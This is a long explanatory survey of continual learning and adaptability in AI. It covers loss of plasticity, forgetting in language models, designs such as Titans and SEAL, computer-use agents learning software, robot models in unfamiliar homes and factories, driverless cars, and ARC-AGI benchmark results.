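Even when forgetting is acceptable, a network can lose the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They made a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each task was to tell two categories apart. The network trained on one pair, was tested on new photographs of that pair, and then moved on to the next.

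With ordinary training, accuracy in this test fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The tasks did not get harder, and forgetting earlier pairs did no harm. The team found similar declines in other settings, including a simulated walking robot on a floor whose friction kept changing.

One cause is that some units in the network stop working. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes the unit's weights so that its input is negative for every example, its output is always zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot revive the unit. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights grew larger over time and the remaining units became less varied.

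*Continual backpropagation* helps a network keep learning by resetting a very small fraction of its units during training. It picks units that contribute little to the layers after them and gives them new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so the reset doesn't disturb the network's current answers. A network trained this way kept learning well through thousands of tasks. The method doesn't reduce forgetting, and may add to it, since a unit that contributes little now may be needed for an older task.

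### Do scale and pretraining help?

The experiments above mostly used small networks that started with random weights, whereas today's language models have billions of weights and have already trained on a vast amount of text. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that large pretrained models resisted forgetting much better than small ones or ones trained from scratch. Resistance grew with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. In larger models, the internal representations of different classes also overlapped less, so training on one class had less effect on the others.

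But *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights, perhaps because the larger models started out better and had more to lose. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes forgetting as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks of the 1980s. That is too strong, given the results from Ramasesh and colleagues and the computer-use experiments below. Kanan and colleagues accept that scale and pretraining change the balance between keeping old abilities and learning new ones, but call for systematic studies of when scale is enough.

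There is less evidence on plasticity. Language models go through pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions and training on human preferences, and they clearly still learn in the later stages. But these stages are few and long, and Dohare and colleagues saw the worst decline after many hundreds of task changes. A model updated every day for years would be closer to their experiment.

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than training on answers from other sources. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this to the model training on its own attempts, which are already close to its usual behavior.

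### Designs that learn during use

Several newer designs build weight changes into the model's normal operation.

| Design | What changes | When | Signal | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | Some of the network's own weights | While reading a long text | Errors in predicting the next token | 3 billion weights |
| Titans | A small memory network inside the model | While reading | The memory's error on each new piece of text | 760 million |
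| Hope | Several groups of weights, each at its own rate | Fast groups often, slow groups rarely | Errors at each level | 1.3 billion |
| SEAL | A LoRA addition to the weights | After receiving a new text or a few examples | Training text that the model writes itself | 7 billion |

TTT-E2E is a form of *test-time training*, training on the input itself. The model reads part of a text, predicts each next token, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. It can then discard most of the text, because the weights hold a compressed version. An outer loop, much like MAML's, chooses starting weights from which these small updates work well. *Learning Long Context at Inference*, a summary of the work, reports that accuracy and speed stay stable up to 128,000 tokens of context, while ordinary language models tend to get slower and less accurate as the context grows.

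Titans (2024), from Google researchers, confines the updates to a separate memory network. The memory learns to return a stored value when it receives a matching key, and both come from the text. When its answer is far off, the slope of the loss is steep and the memory changes a lot, while predictable text changes it little. The model also gradually weakens old entries, at a rate it has learned to set, which keeps the memory from filling up.

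*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, extends this to a range of speeds. It treats a network as nested learning problems, each updating at its own frequency. As IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains, fast parts deal with the immediate context, slower parts pick up more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. The team's prototype, Hope, builds on Titans and did better than a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in the same article, thinks that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce interference with earlier learning, but that the results do not solve forgetting.

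SEAL, or *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), keeps its changes for longer. The model reads a new passage, writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications, and then updates its weights by training on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers after the update. After training on the passages alone, the model correctly answered 33.5% of questions about them without access to the text. Training on its own material raised this to 47.0%, slightly more than training on material from the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the researchers applied one update after another, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

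The first two designs in the table usually discard their weight changes when a new text begins. They use weights as working memory, so they are more an alternative to a longer context window than to continual learning. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear how well any of the designs would work at the larger scale.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that alternates between improving a model's prompt and training its weights by reinforcement learning. On a hard set of multi-step fact-checking tasks, the resulting model scored 21.2% with its own prompt and 17.9% with a prompt written for the original model. Optimising the prompt first and then training the weights did worse than alternating between them, even when the total effort on the prompt was the same. A developer who updates the weights may therefore have to revise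 stored instructions too.

A similar idea is reaching robotics. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system that responds during planning when its predictions are wrong, for instance because an object is lighter than expected.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Researchers tested most of these methods in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in nearly every case.

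Two of the methods leave the weights alone. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a file of advice. Four train all the weights:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains on correct answers.
- SDFT adds distillation, so that the model stays close to its previous version.
- GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.
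- SDPO trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.

The last two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress context. Cartridges trains a block of numbers that the model uses as if it were already-processed text placed before each prompt. In-place TTT is a form of test-time training that resets after each input.

**New domains.** The model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer questions about biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but did not steadily learn the tasks. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been formatting errors, such as putting a correct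 financial figure inside the tags meant for biology answers.

To test whether a model could learn facts that had changed and keep those that had not, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In the main experiment, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers concluded that distillation had corrupted these facts, and they named the general failure to update properly "catastrophic memorizing".

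This finding largely disappears in a cleaner version of the test, reported in the paper's appendix. Many of the original "changes" were only new formatting or reordered lists. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed flat. But neither SDFT nor SFT learned the new facts. GRPO and SDPO learned some, and both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, where SDPO had started at 0.17. These gains are modest and were measured on 50 questions per set.

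GEPA scored highest on changed facts in the original test, partly because it could write new facts into the prompt. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA's optimiser was scored only on changed facts, so it was not penalised for errors on unchanged ones.

In a test where the signal was weak and drifted over time, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, and the researchers tested it on earlier and later years. Guessing gives about 50%. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed around 50%. Cartridges held steady at 55% to 58%. GEPA, ACE and GRPO did worse on future years. GRPO had trouble because the reward was noisy, and when a share price rises by luck, GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning happened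 to predict the rise.

The 62% accuracy for 2020, the last future year available, could easily be due to chance. With 50 test reports, 62% is 31 correct predictions, and guessing would give about 25.

**Changes caused by the agent itself.** In a copy of Gmail, an agent had to complete chains of steps, each depending on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The researchers tested only two methods, on models of different sizes. With ACE, a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. The other method trained an 8-billion-weight model on successful runs by a stronger agent. Before training, the model failed every chain longer than one step. Afterwards, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

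| Kind of change | Methods that did well | Methods that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| New domains | SDFT, with SDPO close behind | GEPA and ACE forgot; Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little |
| Changed facts (cleaner test) | GRPO and SDPO, with small gains | SFT and SDFT hardly learned the new facts |
| Weak, drifting signal | SDFT, SDPO and Cartridges, on limited evidence | GEPA, ACE and GRPO |
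| The agent's own actions | ACE and SFT both helped | No other method tested |

These results make it unlikely that one method suits every kind of change. A plausible reason is that staying close to the previous model helps when old knowledge is still right but hinders learning when a fact has changed. At the 2025 seminar, Martin Mundt made a similar argument about language models trained on 250 years of books. He argued that adding knowledge without forgetting is the wrong goal, because some of what such a model learns becomes obsolete and has to be revised.

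The ranking is less certain and could change with more training or a larger model. In each stage, the weight-training methods received about 500 examples and only about 16 updates. SFT also used a smaller step size than the other three, because larger steps made it collapse.

### Learning unfamiliar software

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, tested weight updates in a setting closer to real work, using agents that look at screenshots and operate programs with a mouse and keyboard. A new software version, a move from Ubuntu to Windows or a lower screen resolution reduced these agents' success rate by up to 51% of its original level.

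Their method needs no human examples. The agent first explores a program and looks through documents made with it. GPT-5 then generates practice tasks from what the agent found. A separate model judges each of the agent's attempts from screenshots and the difference between the starting and final states, and the agent trains on these judgments by reinforcement learning. After each round, GPT-5 makes harder versions of the tasks the agent has mastered and breaks the ones it keeps failing into smaller steps. The judge agreed with people on 93.7% of a sample of attempts.

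When the agent kept practising on the first set of tasks, its success rate in the slide program Impress peaked at 34.2% and then fell to 32.6%. When it got new tasks each round, the rate reached 40.7%.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on up to six programs. The success rate on the program being trained rose by 3 to 29 points, and the average over all six rose too. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The middle column shows separate copies of the model, each trained on only one program. The last column shows one agent that learned Impress, KAlgebra, Calc, Celestia and Writer in that order.

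| Program | Before training | Trained on this program alone | After all five in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 27.0 | 39.2 | 37.3 |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 9.7 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 15.3 | 24.2 | 18.7 |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 10.1 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Writer (documents) | 18.9 | 30.1 | 25.7 |

The agent that learned all five programs in sequence did better on each than the untrained model, so there was no catastrophic forgetting. Some skills may have carried over, since it improved from 51.1% to 66.7% on an email program it had never trained on. But it did worse on each of the five programs than a copy trained only on that program. Writer came last in the sequence, so forgetting cannot explain the agent's lower score there. Shorter training on each program might explain it, or the earlier training may have made Writer harder to learn.

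The smaller model did forget some of what it had learned. Its Impress score fell from 40.7% to 33.9% after it learned two more programs, though it stayed above the original 31.1%. Xue and colleagues found that training noticeably changed only about 20% of the weights, and suggest this helps explain why so much knowledge survived. They leave open why reinforcement learning changes so few weights.

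The practical value is still limited. After training, the agents remained far below human level, and some of the relative gains sound larger than they are. Training raised success on changed versions of Calc by up to 145%, but both models started from low scores in that program. The agents also learned in separate training runs, on many copies of the software that they were free to damage, so this kind of practice would not be suitable for an office worker's only copy of a spreadsheet.

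### What is in use now

Most commercial language models still keep the same weights between releases. Kanan and colleagues say that the prevailing way to add new data is to retrain from scratch, which they consider unsustainable.

Recommendation systems are the main exception. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trains on users' behaviour as it arrives and sends updated weights to the live service every few minutes. The task suits frequent updates because feedback is plentiful and quick, and last month's tastes may no longer matter.

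Cursor, a program for writing code, has done something similar with a language model that suggests the next edit. Whether users accept a suggestion serves as the reward. According to *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), an anonymous explainer, it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect fresh training data from it. By Cursor's own 2025 figures, one such model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. The model is frozen between updates, so it learns from its users as a group a few times a day and does not adapt to one programmer during a session.

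Other companies sell the same cycle as a service. Datawizz (2026) announced a product that turns edits, reopened support tickets and other signals into training data and tests each new version on recent traffic before release. Its press release describes "continuous" as a setting that isn't always on.

Factories have a simpler version of the problem, since products and machines change but the task stays narrow. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, a German maker of machine-vision software, has developed a feature for adapting to changing production conditions. Researchers at the engineering company Bosch tested a method called ReCL on data from high-volume precision machining and on a live stream of machine data. ReCL uses the trained model itself as its store of past examples, so nobody has to keep the originals. The study's summary, in the 2026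 publications list of the Munich machine-learning research centre MCML, claims large gains but doesn't indicate that Bosch uses the method in regular production. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for factory inspection, warns that good test results do not show that a system is ready for use, because errors can build up if nobody monitors the changes.

Researchers at the large laboratories have been optimistic. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. By early October 2026, no leading laboratory had announced the release of a general-purpose model that stores what it learns from each user in its weights. Whether such a model is needed is also disputed. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case that longer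 contexts could serve the same purpose, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

### Why separate weights for each user are expensive

Even with a perfect learning method, storing a separate copy of the model for each user would be a problem. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take up about 16 million gigabytes. Speed would be an even bigger problem.

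A chip has to read all of a model's weights to produce one token. Nvidia's H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes. If 50 people share one model, a single pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. If each person has a separate model, the chip needs 50 passes, which take about a quarter of a second. The 50 models also take up 800 gigabytes, ten times the chip's memory, so most of them would have to be stored elsewhere and loaded when their owner typed something.

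LoRA needs much less storage. If each user's addition is 1/128 the size of the model, as in the table of weights described earlier, it takes up about 0.125 gigabytes, and all the users share the main model. *S-LoRA* (2023) showed that one server can handle thousands of such additions. It is less certain that such a small addition can hold years of experience.

Besides paying for the hardware, a provider that has tested one model would have to test a million, each of which might have lost part of its safety training. A fault that one customer reported might not exist in anyone else's copy. Baseten (2026), which sells hosting for AI models, argues that customers are moving towards narrow specialist models because general ones are hard to update. Baseten would benefit from that shift, but a specialist model does have fewer abilities to lose.

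## How well do robots and vehicles cope with places they have not seen?

Robots learn by much the same methods as game-playing programs, but they get far less practice. The household robots in the tests below carry out 50 commands a second. At that rate, the 256 million steps of practice that each CoinRun agent had would take one robot 59 days without a break, and somebody would have to reset the room after every attempt. Mistakes also do more harm than in a game, where the character starts again at once. A robot that falls down a staircase may need new parts and may hurt someone.

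A game also gives the program an exact copy of the screen. Glare and dirt can degrade the images from a robot's camera, and the robot's own arm can hide the object it is handling. Its motors and grippers also wear out.

Engineers therefore replace most of the robot's physical practice with training in simulation, or they record people steering robots by remote control and train a network to imitate the recordings. When the robot then does well in an unfamiliar building, its success comes partly from what engineers supplied beforehand and partly from what it works out on the spot. Announcements of new robots often don't distinguish between the two.

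### Practice in many simulated worlds

A simulator's settings, such as friction and weight, rarely match the real robot exactly. *Domain randomisation* replaces each single value with a range. Each practice run takes place in a simulated world with its own settings ξ, drawn at random from a distribution p(ξ), and training looks for weights θ that maximise the average reward

E[R(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

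If the range is wide enough, the real world is just one more variation.

Wide ranges can make a robot too cautious, though. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 metres a second. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the floor's coefficient of friction and g is about 10 metres per second squared. That gives 0.4 metres on carpet with μ = 0.5, and 2 metres on wet stone with μ = 0.1. If its policy cannot distinguish the floors, the robot has to start braking 2 metres from every obstacle, which is safe on both but needlessly slow on carpet. If engineers add ice to the range, with μ = 0.05, the robot has to allow 4 metres on every floor.

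A policy with memory can avoid most of this loss of performance. When the robot brakes hard, it slows by 5 metres per second each second on carpet but only 1 on wet stone, so one hard stop is enough to tell the floors apart. Training on varied worlds rewards a network for using such clues, even if its developers don't specify this as a goal.

In the best-known example, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand's networks only in simulation and then had the real hand solve a cube. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, generates harder simulated worlds as training goes on, so engineers don't have to fix the final ranges of the simulation's settings in advance. Policies with memory showed what Akkaya and colleagues call clear signs of emergent meta-learning, meaning they adapted during use, much as the recurrent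 networks did on bandit problems.

The hand adjusted by itself to differences between the simulation and the real hardware. Engineers supplied the simulator, a purpose-built robot platform and a separately trained vision system that estimated the state of the cube. The experiment is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work on a physical robot, but it involved one task on one platform and provides little evidence about how robots cope with unfamiliar places.

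### Working out the ground from recent movement

Walking robots gave a better test of unfamiliar places, because the ground changes under them. The X-15 rocket plane had a controller that tuned itself in the 1960s, but Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* ("rapid motor adaptation"), had networks learn how to do the tuning. A base policy moves the legs, and an adaptation module estimates the conditions.

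Training takes place in simulation, where the true conditions are available. Call them e, a list that includes friction and the weight of any load. One network compresses e into a short summary z, and the base policy learns to choose movements from z and the robot's current state x:

z = E(e), and a = π(x, z).

On real ground nobody can give the robot e. The adaptation module A therefore learns to estimate the summary from the robot's recent states and actions, and training minimises the squared error

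‖A(recent states and actions) − z‖².

The information is there because the same command produces different movements under different conditions. If a force that normally speeds up the delivery robot by 1 metre per second each second produces only half that acceleration, the robot may be carrying twice its usual weight or its wheels may be slipping. The module can leave the cause unidentified as long as its summary leads the base policy to the right movement. Where a heavy load and a slippery floor call for different movements, the module needs further steps to tell them apart.

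Kumar and colleagues put the same policy on a four-legged robot, the A1, and tested it on rocks, sand, pebbles, stairs, concrete, tall vegetation, and slippery and soft surfaces. The robot adapted to each surface by itself, although they had not trained the policy further on the real robot or calibrated the simulator to it. For training, they had supplied a generator of varied terrain and a reward based on the energy animals use to move, but no recorded gaits to copy.

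This is adaptation but not continual learning, because the estimate depends only on recent movement. A robot that crosses the same sand next week has to estimate its properties again. The robot also has less to learn about a patch of sand than about a kitchen, where it has to find the cutlery drawer.

### Robot models in unfamiliar homes

Developers now use *vision-language-action models* to control robots in kitchens. These are networks trained first on images and text from the web, then trained further to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. The designers tested the model only in places absent from its training data.

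The model works in two stages. Given an instruction g such as "clean the kitchen" and an observation o, which consists of camera images and the positions of the joints, it first writes a short next step s, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces a, the next second of movement. The probabilities multiply:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(s | o, g) × π(a | o, s).

The general instruction affects the movements only through the step, so each part can be trained on different data. Captioned pictures from the web help the model decide what to do next, and recordings from other kinds of robots help it grasp things.

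Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of its wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but these recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from fixed robot arms in other homes, robots in laboratories and the web. In a later phase, people also talked robots through whole tasks, one step at a time.

The researchers ran the most realistic test in three homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each home. They gave points for partial progress and reported the share of points earned.

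| Task | Maximum | What earned a point |
|---|---|---|
| Four dishes into the sink | 8 | Picking up each dish; placing each dish in the sink |
| Item into a drawer | 4 | Picking up the item; opening the drawer; putting the item in; closing the drawer |
| Laundry into a basket | 3 | Picking up the garment; placing it in or on the basket; getting it fully inside |
| Making a bed | 5 | Covering the sheets; placing each of two pillows; a very neat blanket; very neat pillows |

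Black and colleagues report that the robot succeeded consistently at the first three tasks in all three homes, often working for two to five minutes from a single instruction. They used bed-making in comparisons in mock rooms. The scoring is reasonable for comparing models but less useful to a householder, because a robot that picked up all four dishes and put each one back on the counter would score 50%. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of how often a robot finishes a job. If the true rate is 80%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

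In the mock rooms, the researchers compared versions of the model trained on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. A version trained on data from the test rooms themselves did about as well as the one trained on 104 other places, so having seen the actual rooms gave little advantage. But this held only with the full mixture of data. Versions trained on the wheeled robots' recordings alone did much worse, including one whose recordings came from the test rooms.

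Without web data, the model's average score on the household tasks hardly changed, but it did significantly worse with unfamiliar objects. In the test of this, the robot had to pick one named object out of five. The correct object was placed farther away, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly at most about 20% of the time. Some of the objects, such as a funnel and safety goggles, belonged to categories missing from the robot training data.

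In a new home, π0.5 is more robust than adaptive. It has little memory with which to learn about the home, and Black and colleagues leave remembering where objects are stored to future work. They also report that the robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. In other failures, its own arm blocked its view of a spill, and it opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

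Physical Intelligence's later model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), has more memory and takes more detailed instructions. It receives up to six past images from each camera, taken a second apart. Its training data also includes failed and clumsy attempts, which earlier developers mostly threw away. A network that imitates both good and bad attempts will learn something in between, so each recording is labelled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model generates images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which the robot can use as goals.

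The researchers tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from training, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, moving furniture parts such as doors and drawers, and wiping up spills. Success meant carrying out the instructions in order. They report a high overall success rate and a clear improvement on π0.5. They also asked the robot to put rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what robots always did in the training data. π0.7 managed this much better than its predecessors, which suggests that it relies less on what usually happens in a scene.

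Two of π0.7's other results also depended partly on its training data or on human help. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of longer, heavier arms about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with those arms. Its training data contained folding by other robots, but no examples of these arms folding laundry. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but a person planned the task and coached it through each step. After engineers train the model's planning stage on that coaching, it can do the job alone.

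Physical Intelligence ran all these home tests itself, but it kept runs from its tests of generalisation out of π0.7's training data, which removes one way the results could have been inflated. Ai and colleagues also admit that when a model has trained on so much data, it is hard to tell how new a test instruction is. This will become harder as datasets grow.

### New robot bodies and car factories

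In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the success rates the company published.

| Robot | Success rates, % |
|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking objects from a shelf 76.3, from a table 68.4, from the floor 45.7 |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb 92, closing a rubbish bag 44, closing a zip bag 40, screwing in a bulb 36, using a dustpan 32 |
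| Franka Duo arms, two-finger grippers | Precise insertion 89.6, sorting tools into sets 78.9, general picking and placing 74.2 |

The gap between taking a bulb out and putting one in probably arises because the robot has to line up the thread by sight and touch. Even when picking something up from the floor, the robot failed more often than it succeeded. At the launch, Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at the company, said that true dexterity was a distant goal and that the robots moved slowly because they had to pause to think (The Star, *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity*, 2026). Innovation Post says the new planning model removes such pauses by working out the next step during the current one. Rao's account is more cautious, even though it comes from the developer.

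A smaller model in the family runs on the robot itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, it "adapts quickly to completely new robots" from fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. That is impressively little data, but "adapts" here means that somebody collects the examples and engineers retrain the model before they put it to work.

The strongest factory result came with the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that robots running it worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took loose parts from bulk containers and arranged them on trays in the order each car on the line required. The company puts their success rate at 96%.

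Neither Infobae nor UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* defines success or gives the number of attempts. If 96% is the success rate for a single part, and a tray holds ten parts with independent errors, the chance of a perfect tray is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. If it is the rate for whole trays, the robots are much closer to being useful without supervision. Rao said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult.

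These factories were also more familiar to the robots than the three homes were to π0.5. Jeff Cardenas, head of Apollo's maker, Apptronik, said the models improved markedly over a few weeks of further training and kept that performance in real production. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model supplied part of the training by turning a scene filmed with real cameras into thousands of simulated trials. Engineers now copy a particular scene closely as well as varying it, which is another way to tackle the problem domain randomisation was meant to solve. On the line, the robot followed the order of work and corrected slips without human help, but it did not have to work out what the job was.

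The same company tested the model on more than 200 tasks in all and claims success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. Those must be relative gains, which would raise a 36% success rate, such as the one for screwing in the bulb, to between 47% and 72%. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things, according to UA.News. The published results fit this. The factory robots reached a high success rate on one prepared job, while the home robots attempted many jobs in unprepared rooms and got partial credit for unfinished work.

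### Driverless cars in new cities

A taxi service has much less freedom to learn from its mistakes, so companies do a lot of the work before they carry passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, first makes detailed maps of an area and drives there with trained staff at the wheel. The maps show where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are. The car has to work out by itself everything that moves or has changed since the map was made, such as a cyclist or a closed lane.

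Wayve, a British company, is trying to reduce that preparation by training a network to drive from sensor data without depending on a detailed map of each city. This is closer to what Physical Intelligence does in homes. Such a network could still need local examples, for instance to learn to drive on the other side of the road. The fairest test would compare a version trained with data from the new city against one trained without it, as in the mock rooms.

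Waymo's published safety data cover places the company has already prepared, so they don't measure how well its cars cope with unfamiliar ones. The data compare Waymo's crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers in the areas it serves, and Waymo made the comparison itself. Pooling several cities can also hide a high crash rate in a city where the service has just started. Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles in familiar cities, with one crash per million miles, and 5 million miles in a new city, with three per million. The pooled rate is 1.1 crashes per million miles, close to the rate in the familiar cities, although the risk in the new city is three times as high.

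Deaths are too rare to reveal such a difference early on. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so it would need about 300 million such miles in the new city to show that it was no worse than people there. Crashes that cause minor injuries or damage are far more common, so counting them by city and by month since launch would show much sooner how well the cars were coping.

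## How is adaptability measured, and what have the tests shown?

A high score on a known task can come from long preparation, so it is weak evidence of how well a system would cope with a new task. Suppose two delivery robots each deliver 90% of their parcels on time in the same building. One had 10,000 practice runs in an exact simulation of the building, while the other has made only 20 trips, all in the building itself. A manager who plans to move one of them to another building next week should choose the robot that needed only 20 trips.

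François Chollet turned this idea into a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, in the wording that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* quotes. In simplified form, for tasks that the system learns to a required standard,

intelligence = average of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

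*Priors* are the system's knowledge before it starts the task, including anything its designers built in. *Experience* is its practice at the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the test situations differ from those it practised on. The two robots have equal skill, but the one that made 20 trips has a far smaller denominator.

Chollet treats all three as amounts of information, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real system. A practical test can only approximate the definition, by using tasks that need little prior knowledge, limiting practice and keeping the test tasks secret. The definition also leaves out much that users care about. A hospital that wants software to read one kind of scan correctly has no reason to care how much practice the software needed.

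### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, runs it and its two successors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

One possible rule is to keep only the largest object. Suppose the first pair starts with a red block of twelve cells and a blue block of four, and only the red block remains in the second grid. This fits both "keep the red block" and "keep the largest block". In the next pair, a yellow block of nine cells stays and a red block of three disappears, so only the rule about size fits both pairs. People solve a puzzle in about 30 seconds on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the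 original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Computers scored poorly at first. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20%, and the best score had risen only to around 34% by early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2024), called this a surprising step up, since GPT-4o had scored 5%.

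ARC-AGI-2 kept the first test's format but required more steps of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each. When the test launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored single-digit percentages. By September 2026, GPT-6 had reached 98.5% on the first test and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Part of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, describes how a developer could do this without seeing the private puzzles. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type are new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by design or by accident.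 It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for the number codes in ARC grids, although nobody had given the model the code.

With such practice, even a very small model can score well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that was trained from scratch only on ARC data and can only work with coloured grids. Training and answering together took little more than four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score is close to o3's, though o3 was tested on private puzzles.

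The software around a model can also raise scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by having an existing model write a program for each puzzle, run it and correct the errors. The average human tester had scored 60%. Poetiq's result partly reflects the skill of the people who designed that software.

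### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In the game labelled cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips or pours paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Players have to discover all of this themselves. The original instructions told a model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to send its next move.

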